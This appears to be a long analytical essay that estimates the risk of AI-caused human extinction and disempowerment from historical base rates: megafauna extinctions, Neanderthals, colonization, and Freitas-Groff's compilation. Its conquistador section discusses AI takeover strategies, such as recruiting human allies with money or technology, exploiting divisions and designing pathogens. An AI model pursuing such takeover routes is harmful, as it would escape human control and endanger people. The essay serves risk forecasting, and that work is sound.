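One of Hanson's jumps was the arrival of humans, which was bad for many large animals. People who worry about AI often see this as the closest precedent, and some of the most worried forecasters start from it. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom attributes gorillas' dependence on people to human brains, since other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws. If machines surpass human brains in general intelligence, humanity's future could depend on the machines in the same way.

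The argument doesn't require AI to be hostile. People displaced gorillas without setting out to, because they wanted meat, timber and farmland, and gorillas lived where the timber and farmland were. Freitas-Groff adds that most arguments for fearing AI are about intelligence in general. If almost any intelligent agent has reason to gather resources and protect itself, intelligent animals should have displaced their neighbours too, so the history of other species is a partial test of the theory.

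### How many species died out

Freitas-Groff collects several rates from that history. The first two are for megafauna, defined here as mammals weighing at least 44 kg, about as much as a sheep.

| What is counted | Rate of extinction |
|---|---|
| Megafauna genera, after humans arrived | 67% |
| Megafauna species, after humans arrived | 50% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals, after humans arrived | 34% |
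| All mammal species, projected over the next 100 years | 16% |
| An island bird species, added risk per mammal predator introduced | 0.6% |
| An island bird species, added risk per mammal herbivore introduced | 0% |

The megafauna figures come from Barnosky (2008), *Megafauna Biomass Tradeoff as a Driver of Quaternary and Future Extinctions*. At least 178 species died out, mostly between 50,000 and 7,000 years ago, and 183 survived. The extinction rate is higher for genera because the lost genera contained fewer species each than the surviving ones.

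These averages hide large differences between continents. Africa lost 21% of its megafauna genera and Eurasia 35%, but North America lost 72%, South America 83% and Australia 88%. One likely reason is that African animals had evolved alongside humans, while animals elsewhere met skilled hunters for the first time. A forecaster might therefore prefer the African rate if they expect AI to arrive gradually, and the Australian rate if they expect it to arrive suddenly. But the African rate may be too low, because some of the most vulnerable animals may have died out before the period these figures cover. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) describes emerging evidence that earlier human species had already begun to cause extinctions.

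Size made an even bigger difference. Svenning and colleagues find that only 11 of 57 plant-eating species weighing a tonne or more survived, a loss of 81%, while very few mammal species under 10 kg died out on the continents. Humans are heavy enough to count as megafauna, but their weight probably wouldn't matter to an AI. If the reference class includes mammals of every size, the 178 losses come to only about 4%, since there are about 4,600 living mammal species. The 16% in the table also covers all mammals, but it is a projection from their current conservation status, and most of the species it counts as losses are still alive.

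The rate for island birds is the lowest partly because it covers only one newcomer at a time. Ten introduced predators with independent effects would together add nearly 6% to a bird species' risk. A forecaster who expects many separate AI systems, each with its own goals, should combine their risks in a similar way. A newcomer's effect also depends on what it eats, not only on how capable it is, as the zero for herbivores illustrates.

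### Were humans to blame?

Half the megafauna species died out after humans arrived, but this is evidence about the effect of a more capable species only if humans were responsible. The climate was also changing quickly in many places, and archaeologists still disagree about what caused the extinctions.

Two studies published in July 2026 show how far apart researchers are on why the largest animals of the Americas died out. In one, described in the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere*, a team led by Ben Potter and James Chatters examined animal bones from 50 early sites in the Americas. They compared the bones with the animals that probably lived nearby, and concluded that mammoths, giant ground sloths and other huge plant-eaters supplied 83 to 88% of people's food. Rabbits and mice must have been far more common, but they hardly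 appear among the bones. The extinctions also followed people southwards. Mammoths and horses disappeared from Alaska about 13,300 years ago, the North American megafauna had gone by 12,800 years ago, and the last of South America's megafauna died out about 11,600 years ago. Potter calls this a strong circumstantial case that hunting was a major cause, with climate change making it worse.

Metin Eren and his colleagues reviewed all 15 North American sites where tools of the Clovis people, who lived about 13,000 years ago, lie alongside the remains of mammoths and similar animals. As Archaeology's *Did Clovis People Hunt Large Animals?* (2026) reports, they could not rule out that people had scavenged the animals. Nobody has found a Clovis point embedded in one of these animals' bones, and butchering a carcass can leave the same wear on a stone point as hunting. Other researchers took the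 chemical signature of an infant's skeleton from the period as evidence of a diet rich in mammoth meat, but Eren's team thinks the signature may come from maggots the mother ate. The team members don't deny that Clovis people probably hunted mammoths sometimes, but they conclude in Popular Archaeology's *Were Clovis foragers in Late Pleistocene North America big-game hunters* that these sites can't show that hunting was routine or that it contributed to the extinctions.

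This is a fair criticism of the Clovis sites, but other evidence also implicates humans. Barnosky notes that extinctions in Australia intensified within a few thousand years of human arrival, when there was no unusual climate change. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* reports, from genetic evidence, that 91% of 139 surviving species declined and that the spread of humans explains the pattern better than climate does. Venugopal, Timmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled climate-human drivers of Late Quaternary megafaunal decline*, simulated about 2,000 mammal species and found that a harsh climate weakened many populations before the spread of humans helped to wipe them out.

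Surovell (2026), in *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations*, simulates a small group of hunters entering a new area and wiping out their prey. The first people are so few that they leave little behind, so archaeologists will tend to date their arrival too late. An extinction that seems to come before humans arrived, or too soon afterwards for them to have caused it, is therefore weaker evidence that they didn't cause it than it appears.

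Cardini (2025), in *Destructive by nature?*, notes that two recent modelling studies reached opposite conclusions, one that climate caused the extinctions and the other that humans did. A forecaster who thought humans caused only half of the extinctions might cut the 50% rate to 25%. That cut would be too large if most of the species would have survived either pressure alone. Cardini argues that humans were decisive even in that case, because most of these animals had survived earlier swings in climate. On current evidence, humans were probably the main cause, and the remaining doubt matters far less than Freitas-Groff's next step.

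### Dividing by the other apes

Other animals have also been cleverer than their neighbours, so Freitas-Groff also averages the 50% for humans over all 450 or so primate species, which gives 0.11%. A milder version of this adjustment uses only the eight living species of great ape, including humans, and gives (50% + 7 × 0%) / 8, or 6.25%.

He does the same with the other mammal counts. For genera, he divides by the four genera of great apes or the 72 genera of primates.

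| Count | Humans alone | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna genera lost | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| Megafauna species lost | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals lost | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammal species, projected losses | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

The division is reasonable because the 50% describes what one species did. Hundreds of species suffered, but nearly all of them suffered because of humans. Another species with human abilities might have done more or less harm. If intelligence were enough to make an animal dangerous to its neighbours, the other apes should have caused at least a few extinctions.

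The averages wrongly treat AI as equally likely to resemble any ape or any primate. If *w* is the probability that AI will resemble humans, rather than other primates, in its effect on other species, the estimate is *w* × 50%. Dividing by eight assumes that *w* is 12.5%, and dividing by 450 assumes that it is about 0.2%. It would be strange to assume 0.2% for a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything, since the machine would then almost certainly have no more effect on the world than a non-human primate does.

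Humans seem to have stood apart because they combined language, planning and technology that improves from one generation to the next. AI systems already use language and write software, so in these respects they are more like humans than like gorillas. Dividing by 450 is therefore very hard to defend. Dividing by eight is easier to defend as a rough allowance for having only one case, but the number of living ape species doesn't measure how unusual humans were. If five of the other ape species had died out before anyone could count them, the estimate would rise from 6.25% to 16.7% without any change in the danger.

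Even dividing by eight probably lowers the estimate too much for a superhuman system. Freitas-Groff includes both the divided and undivided rates, and his weighted average probability of extinction over fifty years is 6.7%. Someone who starts from the 50% rate would reach the same figure by giving AI a 13% chance of resembling humans. A geometric mean, which multiplies odds instead of adding probabilities, gives 0.5%.

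His highest rate for the first ten years is 16.5%. He gets this by multiplying the 67% by 24.7%, his estimate of the chance that, within a decade, AI will have performed as much computation as all humans had by the time of the megafauna extinctions.

### The other human species

Other human species are a better match for people than mammoths, which had no tools or language. They lived in the same places as *Homo sapiens*, ate much the same food and made sophisticated tools, and all of them are extinct. Freitas-Groff leaves them out of his count, presumably because nobody is sure how many of them *Homo sapiens* displaced.

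The best evidence comes from the Neanderthals. Modern humans had spread through Eurasia by about 45,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals probably disappeared between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* groups the proposed explanations under population size, environment, competition and interbreeding, and more than one may be right. Its model shows how small, repeated waves of immigrants could have absorbed the Neanderthals through interbreeding.

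Other recent work suggests that the Neanderthals were already vulnerable. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* presents DNA and archaeological evidence that their range shrank and then expanded again, probably because of the climate. As a result, late Neanderthals across Europe descended largely from one population and had little genetic diversity. According to *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP*, scattered groups may also have lost contact with one another. Nobody has substantiated claims of direct conflict with *Homo sapiens*, but the newcomers' presence alone may have kept Neanderthals out of the best territory.

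A rate can be calculated from all the species in the genus *Homo*, of which there are roughly 18. If *Homo sapiens* displaced only the Neanderthals, and climate or interbreeding explains the other extinctions, the rate is 1 in 18, or 5.6%. That is close to the average for great apes, but the agreement is little evidence for the rate because most of the 18 never met *Homo sapiens*. *Homo habilis*, for example, died out more than a million years before our species appeared, so it can't count as having survived an encounter with it.

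Genetic evidence shows that *Homo sapiens* met at least two other human groups, the Neanderthals and the Denisovans, and neither survives as a separate population. With two cases, the Jeffreys formula gives 83% if *Homo sapiens* displaced both, 50% if it displaced one, and 17% if it displaced neither. These cases are closer to humanity's situation with AI than the megafauna extinctions are, but they are too few and too poorly understood to narrow the estimate.

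The Neanderthal comparison also raises the question of what counts as extinction. *Neandertal Cold Adaptation* notes that the Neanderthals are extinct but some of their genes persist in people today. The nearest equivalent for AI might be people gradually merging with machines, which some would call extinction and others wouldn't. A more important difference is that the last Neanderthals were few and scattered, whereas more than eight billion people are alive today.

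### Surviving without control

Extinction rates don't measure declines among surviving species. According to figures that Freitas-Groff collected in 2022, people use about half of the world's land, and monitored wildlife populations had declined by an average of 69% since 1970. This is an average across populations, so it doesn't mean that 69% of wild animals had disappeared. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* estimates that the total number and weight of large animals fell by 92 to 95% over the past 50,000 years. Of the surviving species it studied, 91% declined. If that share is typical of surviving megafauna, about 95% of all megafauna species either died out or became less numerous.

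Even species that are doing well often depend on human decisions. Svenning and colleagues report that Europe's wolf population has grown by more than 1,800% since the early 1960s, and its beaver and bison populations by more than 16,000%, largely because people have become more willing to tolerate them. The animals had no part in that change, and a future government could reverse it. By the standard under which gorillas count as disempowered, close to 100% of large wild animals are disempowered, whatever the rate of extinction.

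The pattern is much less clear for smaller animals. People have been trying to get rid of rats and mice for thousands of years, with little lasting success. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Freitas-Groff quotes, uses mice to question the gorilla comparison. He argues that chimpanzees never controlled what happened to mice despite being much more intelligent, so a large advantage in intelligence doesn't automatically bring control. He considers the argument from human dominance suggestive but far from conclusive.

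Carlsmith's example of chimpanzees and mice is a good counterexample to the claim that a large gap in intelligence is always enough for one species to displace another. It is less reassuring about AI, because chimpanzees lack the technology to do much to mice even if they wanted to. An AI that could run factories and laboratories would not have that limitation. The example therefore doesn't rule out a threshold that humans have crossed and chimpanzees have not, and a superhuman AI would presumably cross it too.

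### How AI differs from a rival species

If humans killed off the mammoths by hunting them for food, the comparison with AI is weaker, because AI does not eat people and so has no such reason to kill them. Stronger evidence for hunting therefore makes it clearer that humans caused the 50% extinction rate, but also makes that rate less informative about AI.

Freitas-Groff replies that a species can expand without regard to its neighbours through hunting, disease or overuse of resources, and that an AI could do the same. This is more convincing for habitat loss than for hunting. Hunters seek out their prey, and small animals, which Stone Age hunters had least reason to seek out, mostly survived. *Shared traits underlie prehistoric bird extinctions on continents and islands* found the same pattern in birds, with heavier species more likely to die out and relative brain size having no significant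 effect. For an AI that was merely indifferent to people, the projected loss of 16% of mammal species is probably a better guide than the 50%, because modern people destroy habitats on a scale that Stone Age people could not.

An AI also wouldn't need a biological niche. It would have no use for farmland or fresh food, so it might leave people most of what they need. Freitas-Groff notes that there is little evidence for the ecological principle that two similar species can't coexist. But an AI would need energy, materials and space for its machines. Barnosky gives reason to doubt that a newcomer with its own energy supply would leave others alone. Fossil fuels gave people far more energy than living ecosystems could supply, yet more than 90 of the 183 surviving megafauna species have since died out or come under threat of extinction.

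The most hopeful difference is that people design AI. Gorillas had no influence over how humans evolved, whereas developers can choose how to train a system, test it and decide whether to release it. Bostrom counts the chance to make the first move as humanity's one advantage. How much this advantage should lower the estimate depends on how well developers can control what they build. In the 1880s, New Zealand's settlers released stoats because stoats kill rabbits, but could not stop them from killing native birds as well.

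Freitas-Groff accepts that these rates could be too high because humans design AI, but he leans slightly towards thinking they are too low. An AI's absolute level of intelligence may matter as well as its lead over people, especially if it can improve itself. This is the only one of his reference classes for which he has no strong view either way, and he gives it the most weight when he combines them.

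Animals also could not bargain with humans, learn their technology or ally with some of them against others. People facing a more powerful society have often been able to do all three.

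## Contact between unequal human societies

Some societies stayed independent by learning from a stronger power or bargaining with it. Japan copied Western industry and weapons, Siam gave up territory and played Britain off against France, and Ethiopia beat an Italian army in 1896 with rifles from Europe. But most of the peoples who met European colonizers after 1492 lost their independence, and in the Americas most of the Indigenous population died.

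A forecaster can count the people who died, the societies that disappeared, or the states that lost their independence. The first two counts are relevant to extinction and the third to disempowerment, and they lead to very different numbers.

### How many people died

*Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) combines 119 regional estimates and concludes that about 60.5 million people lived in the Americas in 1492. Only about six million remained in 1600, a loss of 90%. The likely range of 87% to 92% reflects only uncertainty about the starting population, because the paper holds the 1600 figure fixed. Earlier estimates of the loss ran from about 40% to 95%, depending on the populations and dates researchers chose.

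*Population Histories and Genomic Diversity of South American Natives* provides separate evidence from the DNA of living people. It estimates that the effective population of Native American groups, a measure based on genetic diversity, fell by an average of 90% after Europeans arrived. The decline ranged from 59% on the Pacific coast of South America to 99% among some Mexican groups. Effective population differs from the actual number of people, but the agreement between the two kinds of evidence makes the lowest of the earlier estimates harder to believe.

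Koch and colleagues think disease was the main cause of the population decline in the Americas. At least eight major diseases arrived, and each disease often killed about 30% of a population that had never been exposed to it. If each of the eight killed 30% of the people still alive, only 0.7⁸, or about 6%, would survive them all. War, slavery and famine made the epidemics deadlier. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* describes a rival view, that disease was only one of several connected causes, including killings, falling birth rates and the loss of infrastructure. The dispute matters for AI because social collapse could follow any kind of takeover, whereas smallpox spread because these particular newcomers carried it.

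The death rate is also much lower if the class includes everyone whom Europeans later reached. Roughly 400 million people lived outside Europe in 1500, so the 54.5 million deaths in the Americas were about 14% of that population. This figure leaves out deaths from conquest and slavery elsewhere, but Asia had long shared many diseases with Europe and did not suffer a comparable collapse. India's population grew under British rule despite terrible famines.

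### How many societies disappeared

*Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) reports that colonization destroyed about 75% of the known Indigenous societies in Brazil. The paper's own data cover 238 societies that survived and are not the source of this figure. If those 238 are the remaining quarter, Brazil once had about 950. The true share destroyed may be higher, because some societies probably vanished before anyone recorded them.

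Among the surviving societies whose records capture the decline, three out of four lost more than 80% of their people. Populations reached their lowest point about nine years after peaceful contact on average, then often grew by around 4% a year. At that rate, a society that had lost 80% of its people would return to its original size in about 41 years.

The 75% is a poor estimate of the chance of human extinction, partly because these societies were small. The median society had 245 people at contact. In simulations by Hamilton and colleagues, a group of two had a 98% chance of dying out within a century, while groups of more than 500 had almost no chance of doing so. A 90% loss would leave about 25 people in a society of 245, but more than 800 million in today's world. The large farming societies along Brazil's coasts and major rivers collapsed too, so size wasn't complete protection. But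 to cause extinction, an AI would have to keep killing people long after it had destroyed every state.

A society can also disappear while its members live on, for example when survivors join a neighbouring group or their children grow up speaking Portuguese. Freitas-Groff considered using figures on vanishing Indigenous peoples, including a projection that 90% of minority languages will die out, but left them out because much of the loss they record is absorption or assimilation. Excluding them is reasonable when counting extinctions but harder to justify when estimating disempowerment, because people who have lost their land, language and government to a stronger society have lost much of their control over the future, even if their descendants do well. As a result, none of his estimates draws on colonial conquest, although it is probably the closest precedent for disempowerment.

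### How many states lost their independence

*Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization* (Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein, 2012) covers 111 present-day countries outside Europe. Western European powers colonized 92 of them, or 83%. Of the other 19, Russia ruled seven and Japan ruled two, Taiwan and South Korea. Including those nine raises the share to 91%. The remaining ten include Japan, China and Thailand.

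Land area gives a similar answer. The historian Philip Hoffman calculates that Europeans had conquered or colonized 84% of the world by 1914, including former colonies in the Americas that were already independent. Europe itself has about 8% of the world's land, according to Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?* If the 84% includes Europe, Europeans had taken 83% of the land elsewhere. If it doesn't, they had taken 91%. (The match with the two country figures is a coincidence.)

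Formal independence may also be too generous a test. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, Turchin argues that the few countries outside European rule, such as China and the Ottoman Empire, were not truly independent. Britain, for example, had fought China to keep the Chinese market open to opium. Ethiopia was independent in 1914, but Ertan and colleagues count it as colonized because Italy occupied it from 1936 to 1941. Japan is the clearest case of a country that met a much stronger West and kept control of its own affairs.

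However, disempowerment is supposed to be permanent, and most of these countries are now independent. In many of them, though, independence went to the colonizers' descendants. Ertan and colleagues cite research showing that in 11.5% of the world's countries, less than a tenth of the population's ancestry is indigenous. Those are the clearest cases of permanent loss for the original inhabitants. The rate of permanent disempowerment is therefore between 11.5% and 91%, depending on how much control a people must recover for their loss not to count as permanent.

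| What is counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| People in the Americas, lost between 1492 and 1600 | 90% |
| People outside Europe, counting only the losses in the Americas | 14% |
| Known Indigenous societies in Brazil that disappeared | 75% |
| Non-European countries that Western Europe colonized | 83% |
| Non-European countries that Western Europe, Russia or Japan colonized | 91% |
| All countries where less than a tenth of ancestry is indigenous | 11.5% |

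Counting by modern country probably understates how often societies lost sovereignty. Brazil counts as one of the 111 cases, although it had hundreds of societies, nearly all of which lost their independence.

European powers took about 450 years to colonize 83% of these countries. A constant risk would have been about 0.4% a year, giving a country only an 18% chance of losing its independence in any given fifty years. The actual risk varied widely. The Aztec Empire fell within about two years of meeting the Spanish, while most of Africa stayed independent until the late nineteenth century.

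### Tasmania, New Zealand and Japan

People who mention colonization in arguments about AI tend to think of the peoples it nearly destroyed. The Taíno of the Caribbean were among the first people Columbus met. Most estimates put the Caribbean population before his arrival at 300,000 to 500,000. By 1570, about 22,000 Indigenous people were left, a loss of 93 to 96%. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived in Tasmania when the British settled there in 1803. About thirty years later, the colonial government exiled most of the few hundred survivors to a smaller island. Both peoples have living descendants who identify with them, though writers long described both as extinct.

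The Māori of New Zealand obtained muskets early, signed a treaty with the British in 1840, and fought them to a standstill in several battles. Their numbers still fell from perhaps 100,000 before contact to about 42,000 in 1896, and they lost most of their land. Nearly 900,000 people in New Zealand now identify as Māori. A forecaster who takes Tasmania as the typical case will expect near-total destruction, one who takes New Zealand will expect heavy losses after which the population recovers but sovereignty does not, and one who takes Japan may expect neither outcome.

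Ertan and colleagues avoid this problem by counting every case and comparing the countries that escaped colonization with those that did not. Countries with a longer history of farming and organized states, or with more advanced technology in 1500, were less likely to become colonies. These differences account for about a quarter of the variation in which countries escaped. Adding distance from Europe, latitude and malaria brings the total to over half.

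The societies furthest behind Europe escaped least often, which suggests that the average rate is too low for a very large gap in ability. Early resilience may also not last. The Mughal Empire, founded in 1526, was at first too strong for Europeans to dominate, but Britain took over India after the Mughals had weakened and Europe had pulled ahead. An AI that kept improving could likewise overcome defences that had worked against earlier AIs.

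### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Many people assume that a group can take over the world only if it has more power than everyone else combined. To get there, it would have to start out as strong as a major state or grow much faster than its rivals for a while. Daniel Kokotajlo challenges this assumption in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), using three conquests from the early sixteenth century:

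- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521.
- Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men.
- Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean so that Portugal could control the trade between them. Portugal was tiny and had no obvious overall lead in technology over India or the Middle East.

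Kokotajlo concludes that a small group with modest advantages in technology and strategy can sometimes take power over a large region within a few years. If so, an AI might become dangerous before it was stronger than all of humanity. He stresses that he isn't a historian and that three cases don't prove anything about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says he has since read more history and hasn't changed his overall opinion.

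One objection is that disease accounts for much of the Europeans' success. Smallpox killed 30 to 50% of Mexico's Indigenous people in 1520, in the middle of Cortés's campaign, and reportedly a similar share in Inca lands a few years before Pizarro's. Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Afonso. Ertan and colleagues provide a broader test using malaria, which endangered the Europeans themselves. They find that it delayed colonization but had no significant effect on whether it happened. Disease therefore explains the death toll in the Americas much better than it explains why so many states lost their independence.

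Local allies are a bigger problem for the claim that a few hundred men defeated an empire. Perhaps 98% of Cortés's army came from peoples who were already enemies of the Aztecs, so the Spanish in effect joined a local war and ended up in control. But an AI could also recruit people by offering them money, technology or victory over their rivals, so the role of allies doesn't make the precedent more comforting. The Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, kept some privileges but came under Spanish rule like everyone else.

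Pizarro also arrived just as the Incas were finishing a civil war. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo expects to find that disease mattered in Peru mostly because it reduced the number of native troops and helped start that war. The modern world is divided too, so the objection doesn't clearly favour either side. But the Incas knew almost nothing about what the Spanish had done elsewhere, whereas people have been discussing AI takeover for decades and may recognize an attempt sooner.

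The three conquests can't provide a base rate, because Kokotajlo picked them for their success. If they were the only attempts, the Jeffreys formula would give the next one an 88% chance of success. If thirty similar expeditions had set out and only these three had succeeded, it would give 11%. Some expeditions did fail. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida, and four survived. Afonso failed to take the port of Aden in 1513, and he never controlled the large states inland. The three cases are therefore good evidence that a small group can take over quickly, but they don't show how often such attempts succeed.

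### Would an AI behave like a colonizer?

Colonizers often had a selfish reason to keep people alive, because they wanted them to work in mines and plantations and pay tribute, although they worked many of them to death. In Tasmania, settlers mostly wanted the land for sheep and had little use for its inhabitants. An AI that could do all the work itself would have even less use for people. Unlike human colonizers, though, it would not need the same farmland and water as the people already there.

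Conquered people could also join the conquerors' society by marrying into it and learning its language. They sometimes won over its members, such as Bartolomé de las Casas, the Spanish friar who publicized the killing of the Taíno. The assimilation that Freitas-Groff excluded from his count spared many lives, but an AI might offer humans nothing like it.

The gap in ability may be harder to close as well. Japan caught up with the West in about half a century because its people were just as intelligent as Europeans and mainly lacked Western machines and institutions, which they could copy. People can't copy a superhuman mind in the same way, though they might use other AI systems to defend themselves.

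An AI would have no natural immunity advantage comparable to the Europeans', although it might be able to design a pathogen. Without such a pathogen, the 90% death rate is probably too high a starting point. Recent contacts in the Amazon also show how much depends on the stronger side's conduct. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) covers 117 epidemics in 59 Indigenous societies between 1875 and 2008. The epidemics killed a quarter of the population on average, but the few since 2000 all killed less than 5%.

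Co-author Kim Hill, who was present soon after several first contacts, reports that deaths can fall almost to zero if a team provides food and constant medical care. Only one of 25 Ache people contacted in Paraguay in 1978 died as a result. The technological gap was far wider than in 1492, so a wide gap doesn't make mass death inevitable. This is encouraging for anyone who thinks developers can make AI systems care about people and prepare for their arrival. But the people receiving care had little control over whether it continued, which is less reassuring about disempowerment. Missionaries looked after the Yora of Peru well for up to six months, then went on leave, and dozens of people died within a few weeks.

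## The whole range side by side

Across the four comparisons, the rate of extinction runs from almost nothing to 75%, and the rate of disempowerment from 11.5% to nearly 100%.

| Comparison | Extinction, low | Extinction, high | Disempowerment, low | Disempowerment, high | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past technologies | 0.6% | 6.3% | | | Threatening inventions, over fifty years | Freitas-Groff |
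| Industrialization | | | | | Industrial revolutions (one case) | |
| Displaced species | 0.04% | 67% | 91% | nearly 100% | Extinction: all mammal species (low), genera of large mammals (high). Disempowerment: surviving species of large animals | Freitas-Groff; *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* |
| Unequal societies | about 0% | 75% | 11.5% | 91% | Extinction: Indigenous societies in Brazil. Disempowerment: present-day countries | Hamilton and colleagues; Ertan and colleagues |

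The comparison with past technologies gives no figure for disempowerment because nobody has counted how often an invention took away people's control over their future. The comparison with industrialization gives no figures at all. Industrialization happened only once, so a formula for the probability of extinction mostly returns the prior put into it, and the rate of disempowerment depends on whether people correspond to the horses or to the factory owners.

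Several of the other figures are rough substitutes. The 91% for displaced species is the share of surviving species whose numbers fell, which isn't quite the same as losing control. The figure of nearly 100% is based on the standard by which gorillas count as disempowered. The low extinction figure for human societies comes from simulations in which groups of more than 500 people almost never died out.

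The table leaves out Koch and colleagues' estimate that the Americas lost 90% of their population, because a people can survive a loss of that size. Hamilton and colleagues put the loss in Brazil above 95%, yet a few of today's Brazilian societies apparently recovered from fewer than ten members.

### A compilation of base rates

Many of these figures come from the compilation that Freitas-Groff published in 2023. He calls it a rough, non-academic exercise and encourages readers to adjust its numbers. The compilation won one of two second prizes, worth $37,500, in a contest for essays that might change the views of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on AI. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports that the contest received 135 submissions and that the judges didn't endorse every conclusion in the winning ones.

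He looked for classes of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI could plausibly belong to. For each class, he recorded how often the events caused extinction or a serious malfunction, what share of resources the newcomer took, or how often the world changed dramatically. Some of his choices were practical, such as limiting the species class to animals partly because the research was easier to find and understand. This excludes the bacteria that may have set off a global ice age, although he mentions them.

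He starts with equal weights, then reduces them for estimates that largely repeat one another and sometimes adjusts them because one class seems much more relevant. Species get the most weight, followed by other alleged extinction threats, and the remaining classes get far less. He invites readers to copy his spreadsheet and try other weights.

Freitas-Groff converts human history into computing time by estimating how much computation all human brains together had performed by the time of the megafauna extinctions and by the present day. He then uses forecasts of computing power from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate the chance that AI will match those totals within a given period. He puts the chance of matching the modern total at about 22% within ten years and 100% within fifty. He also gives some weight to the possibility that AI would move no faster than a biological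 species, in which case it would cause almost no extinctions in either period.

With this adjustment, Freitas-Groff's average for the species class is 1.6% over ten years, 6.7% over fifty and 8.9% over the whole course of an event. The conversion assumes that harm grows with computation, which is doubtful because an AI could do a century's worth of thinking in an afternoon and still have to wait for someone to build a factory. He accepts that persuading or killing large numbers of people may take real time, which is one of his reasons for keeping the slower timescale in the calculation.

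His results for extinction within fifty years are as follows.

| Class | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced species | 0% | 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Other alleged extinction threats | 0% | 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| Past technologies | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| AI incidents to date | 0% | 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Product defects | almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
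| All classes combined | | | 3.75% | 0.032% |

He trusts the classes for AI incidents and product defects least. For AI incidents, he extrapolates from at most a few dozen deadly incidents to one that kills eight billion people, using statistical distributions that all failed tests of fit. The figures for defects range from about a 1 in 5 billion chance of dying from recalled meat to a 58.5% chance that a car model is recalled within fifty years, and it is unclear which of these a defect in a superhuman AI would resemble.

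Freitas-Groff puts the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with means of about 0.03% to 4%. The top of this range is far below 67% because the range comes from different ways of combining the classes, while 67% is a single entry. He notes that only the fate of the megafauna gives an extinction rate in the middle or high double digits, so people who reach such a high probability from base rates must rely heavily on that case.

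The 2070 date is misleading because the underlying rates cover the first fifty years after superhuman AI arrives. A forecaster who expects it in 2060 should start from the ten-year average, an arithmetic mean of 1.0%, and also allow for the chance that superhuman AI doesn't arrive by 2070.

### Control of resources

Freitas-Groff also estimates that AI will control between 5% and 60% of the resources that people would otherwise have, with means of about 16% to 26%. These numbers are much higher than the ones for extinction, and he says the gap surprised him. But they are average shares, not probabilities of disaster. An average share of 20% could mean a 20% chance that AI takes everything or a certainty that it takes a fifth.

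Freitas-Groff suggests that the risk of existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, should fall between his figures for extinction and his figures for control. The risk could also be higher than the expected share of resources that AI takes. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI takes half of all resources and a 60% chance that it takes none. The expected share is 20%, but if losing half is enough to disempower humanity, the probability of disempowerment is 40%.

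The average also combines different kinds of quantities. One component is the share of land and animal life that humans have taken over, and another is the share held by governments and corporations. A third extrapolates the automation of work, which the highest estimate puts at 69% of work activities, but a company that automates its warehouse still decides what the robots do. The last component is the probability that a major invention transforms the world, which is not a share.

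Some of the published averages can't be right either. The arithmetic mean for AI's share of the economy over fifty years is 30.5%, although the lowest estimate is 34.3%. The 26% at the top of the range for control is a fifty-year geometric mean, which should lie between the geometric means for ten years (0.8%) and for the whole course of an event (3.3%). In the extinction table, the geometric mean for AI incidents is above the highest estimate, but that class has so little weight that the error hardly matters.

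### Two ways to average

Freitas-Groff's combined extinction figures of 3.75% and 0.032% differ by a factor of almost 120, entirely because of the averaging method. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of estimates. The geometric mean is based on odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. It is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* odds, converted back into a probability.

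An invented example shows why the results differ so much. Suppose four equally weighted comparisons imply extinction risks of 0.001%, 1%, 10% and 67%. Their arithmetic mean is 78.001% / 4, or 19.5%. Their odds are about 0.00001, 0.0101, 0.111 and 2.03, which multiply to 0.000000023. The fourth root of that product is 0.0123, which is the geometric mean of the odds and corresponds to a probability of 1.2%.

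If the most optimistic comparison implied a risk of one in a billion instead of 0.001%, the arithmetic mean would still be 19.5%, but the geometric mean would fall by a factor of ten, from 1.2% to 0.12%, even though both optimistic figures round to zero for most purposes. Similarly, if the first figure stayed at 0.001% and the 67% became 99.9999%, the geometric mean would jump from 1.2% to 25%, while the arithmetic mean would rise only from 19.5% to 28%.

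Freitas-Groff's list of other extinction threats includes one extreme case, the collapse of the vacuum of space, with a yearly probability of at most 1 in 10⁶⁶⁰. If all 16 yearly figures in the list had equal weight, their geometric mean would be about 1 in 10⁴⁸. Without the vacuum entry, it would be about 1 in 18 million. His published average is close to the second number, so he can't have given the vacuum entry equal weight at its listed value.

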